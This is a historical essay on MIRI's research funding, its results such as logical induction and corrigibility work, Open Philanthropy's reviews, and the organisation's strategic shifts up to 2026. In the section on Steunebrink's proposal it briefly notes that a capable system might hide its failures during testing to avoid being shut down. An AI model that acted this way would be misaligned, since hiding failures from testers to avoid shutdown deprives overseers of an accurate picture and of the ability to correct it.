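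Evans's project dealt with a weakness in existing methods of learning what people want. Those methods assume that people always choose the best way to get it. A system that made this assumption would conclude that someone who procrastinates prefers not to finish the work. Evans and Taylor wanted algorithms that could infer preferences correctly from imperfect behaviour.

FLI also gave $111,757 to CFAR, the organisation that had taken over MIRI's rationality training, and $20,000 to Kaj Sotala, a MIRI research associate. MIRI did not count either grant as its own.

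MIRI (2016) reported receiving $166,943 from FLI in 2015, or 10.5% of that year's contributions of $1,584,109. Part of this was not for MIRI's own research. The figure fits a first instalment of about $81,000 for Fallenstein's project plus the full AI Impacts and Kumar awards. If MIRI counted this way, the grant for its technical agenda supplied only about 5% of its contributions that year.

Peter Thiel stopped supporting MIRI in 2015, the same year the new money arrived. His foundation had given about $250,000 in 2014, and FLI's payments made up for about two thirds of that loss. Contributions to MIRI still grew by 28%, so most of the growth must have come from other donors.

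### What Fallenstein proposed

Fallenstein's project had the same title as MIRI's overview paper at the time, and took its problems from the same agenda. The proposal had to explain how anyone could usefully study superintelligent systems before they existed. Its answer was an analogy with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian scientist who in 1903 described a simple model of a multistage rocket and derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions:

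Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. To gain twice the speed of its exhaust, a rocket must start about 7.4 times as heavy as it ends up. The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance, so engineers could not launch a rocket with it alone, but it shows how quickly the fuel requirement grows. Fallenstein hoped that toy models of AI systems, and formal foundations for reasoning about them, would give later engineers a similar start.

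The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Tsiolkovsky could rely on laws of motion that every real rocket would obey, while Fallenstein had no comparable laws for superintelligent systems. Nobody could be sure that the toy models would resemble the machines people eventually built. Fallenstein's team accepted this risk. FLI's Revathi Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* that the team thought early work might prove irrelevant but failing to prepare could be worse.

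The proposal had three main aims:

1. to improve toy models of corrigible agents
2. to develop formal foundations for embedded agents
3. to overcome obstacles to flexible cooperation between agents.

Fallenstein also hoped to start work on "ontology identification". If programmers state a goal in terms of people, for example, but the system's model of the world contains only particles, the system needs some way to tell which arrangements of particles are people.

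### MIRI's results in 2015

MIRI had expected modest progress on corrigibility, the first of its aims for 2015, but judged that it had made only limited progress. Its researchers fixed some minor defects in their models but had no breakthrough. MIRI suggested that the problem might be less tractable than it had thought, or that researchers might first need a better account of logical uncertainty. Russell and his co-authors had been more optimistic in January.

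MIRI did better than it expected on embedded agents and logical uncertainty, which it treated as closely related. Its main advance was to split logical uncertainty into two subproblems. One is to respect known logical relations. If a program cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of the two outputs must add to no more than 1, even if nobody has time to run it. The other is to learn from patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of π should expect 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof. MIRI found a separate algorithm for each, but the two approaches seemed incompatible.

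In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI combined them in a method called logical induction. It assigns high probabilities to provable statements and low ones to disprovable statements long before anyone could produce the proofs. It also learns to trust its own future beliefs without paradox. Fallenstein's team counted this as progress on embedded agents and called it one of their two or three largest results to date.

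MIRI reported modest progress on cooperation, as it had expected. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, which extended the earlier result on the Prisoner's Dilemma to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, as any real program must. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about using proof length to reason about what would happen if an agent acted differently, but Sam Eisenstat disproved both the original and a revised version.

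None of these results can be credited to the FLI grant alone. The grant was a small part of MIRI's income, and some of the work was finished before the grants were due to be paid. Kumar and Fallenstein, for example, showed in a theorem prover how to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that no system can keep passing on the same task forever. They presented that paper in late August 2015, and the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists 1 September as the payment date. The split of logical uncertainty came in late 2015 and early 2016, so the grant may have contributed to it, but donors who gave MIRI far more in total deserve at least as much credit.

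### A rival approach from Switzerland

FLI also gave $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, to study how a machine that improves itself could stay benevolent. This is close to MIRI's question about trust in a successor, but Steunebrink rejected proof-based methods from the start. In his abstract, reprinted in Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), he argued that the assumptions behind a proof describe the real world inaccurately, that systems relying on proof run into Löb's theorem and progressively lose trust in their successors, and that finding provably beneficial changes takes either tremendous foresight or an impossibly long search.

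Steunebrink proposed "experience-based AI" instead. Such a system makes very small, reversible changes to itself, tests them against experience, and keeps only those that work. It starts with little built-in code and learns under the supervision of teachers, who check what it has understood before the next lesson and can correct its mistakes while the stakes are still low.

This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but tests provide good evidence only if the system behaves the same way outside them. A capable system might hide its failures if it expected people to shut it down for them. The organisers of a workshop on error tolerance raised this problem in June 2016, during a colloquium series that MIRI hosted in Berkeley. Steunebrink presented some of his ideas in the same series. MIRI's own work was also moving away from strict proof by then, since logical induction uses probabilities.

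FLI's profiles of the two projects list publications under each grant, but the lists are a poor guide to what the grants achieved. The first item under Steunebrink's grant is a technical report from 2013, two years before the competition.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants after the projects had run for a year and a half. The review was fairly critical, although it was not independent. Daniel Dewey, one of the people whose judgements it reports, had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read the text before publication.

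Open Philanthropy cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but only as a rough indication of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. It thought its own money had added little to these numbers, because FLI would have held the competition anyway.

Dewey judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had low confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy offered its money. Six of those eight appeared to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

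Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would have been "somewhat likely" to do similar work without the money. It did not name them, but the description fits MIRI well. MIRI had published its agenda before Musk made his pledge, and Fallenstein proposed to "continue our preliminary efforts" on two of the three aims.

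Open Philanthropy worried that some academic researchers would describe their existing work as relevant to safety instead of trying to solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. FLI had tried to prevent this by favouring research that conventional funders would not support, but a review panel cannot easily tell from a proposal what an applicant would otherwise have done. The grants were also too small to redirect many careers. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Fallenstein's project received about $83,000 a year.

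The competition and the open letter may have had more influence on other funders. An NSF programme director contacted Russell, partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the NSF to include language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants themselves had contributed. Lempel concluded that taking part in the competition had been worth the $1,186,000, but he was less sure it had been worth his time.

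## How MIRI described its place in the field, 2015 and after

In 2015, MIRI gave its supporters two different accounts of how AI risk had become a mainstream subject. In March, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave most of the credit to other people. In July, the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser, his successor, Nate Soares, gave much more of the credit to MIRI's early supporters.

### From Muehlhauser's account to Soares's

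In MIRI's review of 2014, Muehlhauser called the launch of the field "a team effort" in which MIRI defined open problems and tried to solve them, while FHI, CSER and FLI spoke to the public, built coalitions and approached funders and policymakers. He noted that the division was messier in practice, since FHI had also done some technical research and MIRI some outreach. He admitted that MIRI's research programme had grown less in 2014 than he had planned, mostly because he had too few staff to do the recruiting.

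Soares, who had come to MIRI from Google about a year earlier, became executive director on 1 June. Muehlhauser left for GiveWell, the charity evaluator that ran Open Philanthropy jointly with the foundation Good Ventures. In his first message as director, Soares credited Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and, "in no small part", years of work that MIRI's supporters had made possible.

In MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, published on 16 July, he called the conference the turning point, but told long-time backers that much of the momentum could plausibly be traced to early summits, blogs, research and outreach. He wrote that many other groups were only starting to think about alignment, while MIRI already had "a host of ideas" and needed people and money to carry them out.

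The two accounts are compatible, because Muehlhauser was explaining one year's publicity and Soares was looking back over a longer period. But Soares was about to ask his readers for donations, which is a good reason to check his claims.

### Was there a consensus?

Soares wrote that he had arrived in Puerto Rico expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Nearly anyone who works on AI could agree with that, so it does not show that the participants had accepted the risk from superintelligence. The open letter supports only the weaker claim, and the attached research priorities document reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

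Open Philanthropy's staff had also attended the conference. In GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published in August, they wrote that they did not know how far the signatories supported research on losing control of advanced AI. They thought there was reason for concern either way. If the signatories did support it, the problem deserved more attention. If they did not, they had signed without engaging with the question, and the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so.

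The second half of this argument is weak because a signatory could have considered the risk, found it unconvincing, and signed because of the other topics, as Bart Selman appears to have done.

Soares knew that many researchers disagreed with him. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 June, he said that some thought AI was hundreds of years away, while others thought alignment was urgent but did not think better theory was what was missing. He also described a recent dinner with AI scientists who all expected AI to advance rapidly once it reached human level, though some were very sceptical about long-term safety.

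### Were there fewer than five people?

Soares wrote that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares were MIRI's three full-time researchers then. In the June question session, Soares said Stuart Armstrong at FHI was doing similar work, which brings the count to four.

However, the number depends on a narrow definition. When someone asked whether anybody outside MIRI was doing "Friendly AI research", Soares replied that it depended on whether the term covered confining an AI system or making machine learning easier to understand. If it meant only the theory of highly reliable advanced agents, he knew of nobody outside MIRI working on it.

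Soares contrasted the handful of people who fit the narrow definition in 2014 with the AI researchers who were "pivoting" to alignment in 2015. This comparison makes the field's growth look larger than it was, because most of the 37 teams that FLI had just funded were not doing MIRI's kind of work. By the narrow definition, the field had hardly grown. MIRI's research team still had three members in July 2015, because Patrick LaVictoire had joined in March and Soares had moved into management.

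### Was Puerto Rico the birthplace of the field?

Soares predicted only that "some" people would come to see the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment. The ideas were older. Open Philanthropy later noted that MIRI had written publicly and in depth about the problem as early as 2001, and Muehlhauser's March review treated the field as already existing at the beginning of 2014, though smaller and less healthy. The name also came from earlier discussions, in which MIRI asked Stuart Russell about alternatives to "Friendly AI". Soares recalled, without being certain, that Russell suggested "AI alignment".

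In 2015, established researchers and large funders became involved. The main AI conferences began to hold sessions on safety. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) listed further signs that alignment was going "(relatively) mainstream". Russell and his students were working on value learning and corrigibility, DeepMind and FHI had collaborated on corrigibility, and researchers at Google and OpenAI, among others, had published the research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Soares's description of the conference as a "turning point" is therefore more accurate than his description of it as a "birthplace".

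The claim that MIRI's early supporters were responsible for much of the momentum is harder to test, because Soares did not say how much they contributed or in what way. Open Philanthropy's staff gave it some outside support when they wrote that informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to their decision to investigate AI risk, which they eventually made one of their focus areas. Jaan Tallinn, who helped fund the conference, was also a MIRI donor.

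### What MIRI did with the attention

MIRI used the new interest mainly to recruit. In the summer of 2015 it ran six workshops and sponsored a three-week fellows programme for mathematicians and computer scientists that it had created with CFAR. According to MIRI's review of 2015, these events led directly to job offers to two participants, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant joined in December and led the work on logical induction the following year.

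Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch also joined in the second half of the year, and by December the research team had grown from three to six. MIRI began paying its research associates, who worked from other institutions, and opened an online forum where its researchers and collaborators posted 139 articles that year. Russell and Selman became research advisers, even though Selman was not very worried about superintelligence.

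The summer fundraiser was an experiment. MIRI had previously asked large donors to match smaller gifts up to a fixed total. This time it set five targets and explained what it would do at each:

| Target | What MIRI planned |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continue its current work and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Expand to about ten core researchers and start side projects |
| $1.5 million | Recruit leading mathematicians from around the world and make better job offers |
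| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, host specialised conferences and build up reserves |
| $6 million | Start at least one new research team with a different approach to alignment |

In the opening announcement, MIRI told donors that it was "well-positioned to shape this field" and that a "significant portion" of the research priorities document was drawn from its work, although only the long-term part of the document cites MIRI.

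Soares (2015) reported that the fundraiser brought in a final total of $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each. It was MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then and raised over 50% more than the 2014 summer challenge. MIRI passed its second target but did not reach ten core researchers that year, and it slowed hiring in the first half of 2016 to train its new staff.

New donors also helped replace Peter Thiel's support, which ended that year. An anonymous funder gave $219,000, and at least $137,023 came through the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving and the Effective Altruism Foundation.

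### The argument over evidence

Some of MIRI's critics accepted that AI safety deserved research but thought MIRI was doing the wrong kind. In May 2015 a LessWrong member who had been running a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays announced their departure in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. The critic argued that Yudkowsky and his readers drew firm conclusions about AI from analogies and thought experiments, which can suggest what to test but are not evidence.

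The critic saw the study of asteroids as a model of good work on a catastrophic risk. Astronomers built telescopes to find out which asteroids cross the Earth's orbit, and collected meteorites and sent probes to learn what asteroids are made of. Researchers could similarly run experiments to find out how AI systems represent their goals, or which methods of confining them work. The critic recommended donating to FLI for research of this kind, "not MIRI".

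One reader replied that experiments are not always possible or the best method. Theory has served mathematicians and cryptographers well, and nobody can run a trial comparing worlds with and without MIRI. People who insist on experiments may neglect important questions because they are hard to test. These are good reasons to do some theory, but they do not show that MIRI had chosen the right theory.

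The critic was also wrong about what FLI did. FLI funded research but did not do it, and six weeks later it chose MIRI as a grantee. Still, most of its money went to other groups, many of them working with existing methods, so someone who wanted more practical research had a reason to prefer FLI.

Soares answered a similar question in June, when a participant asked how MIRI could make its work relevant without feedback from real advanced AI. He compared MIRI to Andrey Kolmogorov, the mathematician who gave probability theory its modern axioms. Kolmogorov could not have said how likely his work was to be useful, because he was still working out what "likely" meant. But gamblers, insurers and scientists had been calculating probabilities for centuries, so Kolmogorov could check his axioms against what they did, while MIRI had no comparable body of practice to draw on.

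Another participant asked whether MIRI's work might be irrelevant, or might even help someone build a dangerous system. Soares accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI closer. He thought the work was still worth doing, because he expected the default path to end badly almost regardless of timing. He would rather have ten years and systems built on well-understood foundations than twenty years in which people spent 19 on "hacks" and the last one on patches. The argument depends on his pessimism, since someone who expects ordinary engineering to produce reasonably safe systems would consider ten lost years a serious loss.

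Soares also acknowledged that MIRI was isolated from academia. He said journals had rejected several of its papers because of their "weird AI motivation", and one of his priorities was to increase contact with mainstream researchers.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research much more closely in 2016. MIRI sent it four papers and an unpublished result, logical induction, as its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper, and it commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

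Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It judged the total output it had reviewed to be roughly comparable to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. However, its outside reviewer found the theorem-prover paper by Fallenstein and Kumar technically impressive. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

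The sample was not ideal, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and no outside reviewer saw logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. All four advisers had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed research much closer to existing machine learning. One of them, Paul Christiano, had thought about these questions the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. But the advisers' point about deep learning looks stronger now than in 2016, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are built on it.

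Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the yearly sum it had considered. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. But it also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. If so, MIRI's early outreach had held back some of the acceptance that Soares credited it with producing.

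On 6 September MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the grant "isn't a full endorsement", described the reviews as "generally negative" and accepted most of their criticisms as reasonable. It had roughly predicted them. Its main reply was that two of the papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded more groups in the field. On balance, it remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research.

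### Changes of strategy, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 MIRI began a second research agenda, led by Taylor, on the assumption that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning, and expected to devote about half of its research effort to it. MIRI also gave its original agenda a narrower title, "Agent Foundations", to make clear that other approaches were possible. Soares had already said this in 2015, when he offered to start a second team for $6 million. But he still believed that without MIRI, the most long-term and poorly understood parts of the problem would be "almost entirely neglected".

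MIRI made a much larger change in 2023. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) lists MIRI's first objective as an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, followed by public communication and then research. Ten years earlier, MIRI had decided to leave most outreach to others and concentrate on mathematics.

In December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as finding ways to halt the development of superintelligence and discussing them with policymakers. It had already drafted a treaty to accompany the release of its book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That month it held its first fundraiser since 2019, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* gives the total as $3,409,437. This was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser, but only 56% of the $6 million goal.

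On 12 May 2026 MIRI wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome would be catastrophe. Its 30 June update, *Announcing* (2026), reported a Fox News segment, Soares's appearance at a CNBC summit for chief executives, and six new papers by MIRI's governance team. MIRI also launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

### Yudkowsky's later view of the conference

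Yudkowsky came to see the attention AI risk received in 2015 as a failure. In a February 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, he recalled a conference on AI risk that Musk had attended, evidently the one in Puerto Rico. He had hoped that powerful people were finally taking notice. He said that "what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI", which he called nearly the worst possible response.

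Yudkowsky objected to OpenAI's original ideal of openness because, even if researchers learned to make a powerful system safe by limiting what it could do, anyone who obtained a copy could remove the limits. He thought Musk had chosen openness because Musk's friends called him a Luddite for worrying about AI.

Yudkowsky gave no evidence for this account of Musk's motives, and he left out the open letter and the grants, which also followed from the conference. OpenAI was founded eleven months after the conference, and Musk was already worried about AI before he went to Puerto Rico, so he might have helped start it anyway.

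MIRI's public updates at the time showed none of this alarm. Its January 2016 newsletter, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute (2016), simply reported that Sam Altman and Musk had brought together leading researchers to form a $1 billion nonprofit. That July, MIRI listed OpenAI among the groups it had built closer relationships with. In the summer of 2015, Soares had warned donors that the new momentum might fade or go entirely into short-term projects such as safer drones and driverless cars, but not that people worried about advanced AI might decide to build it themselves.
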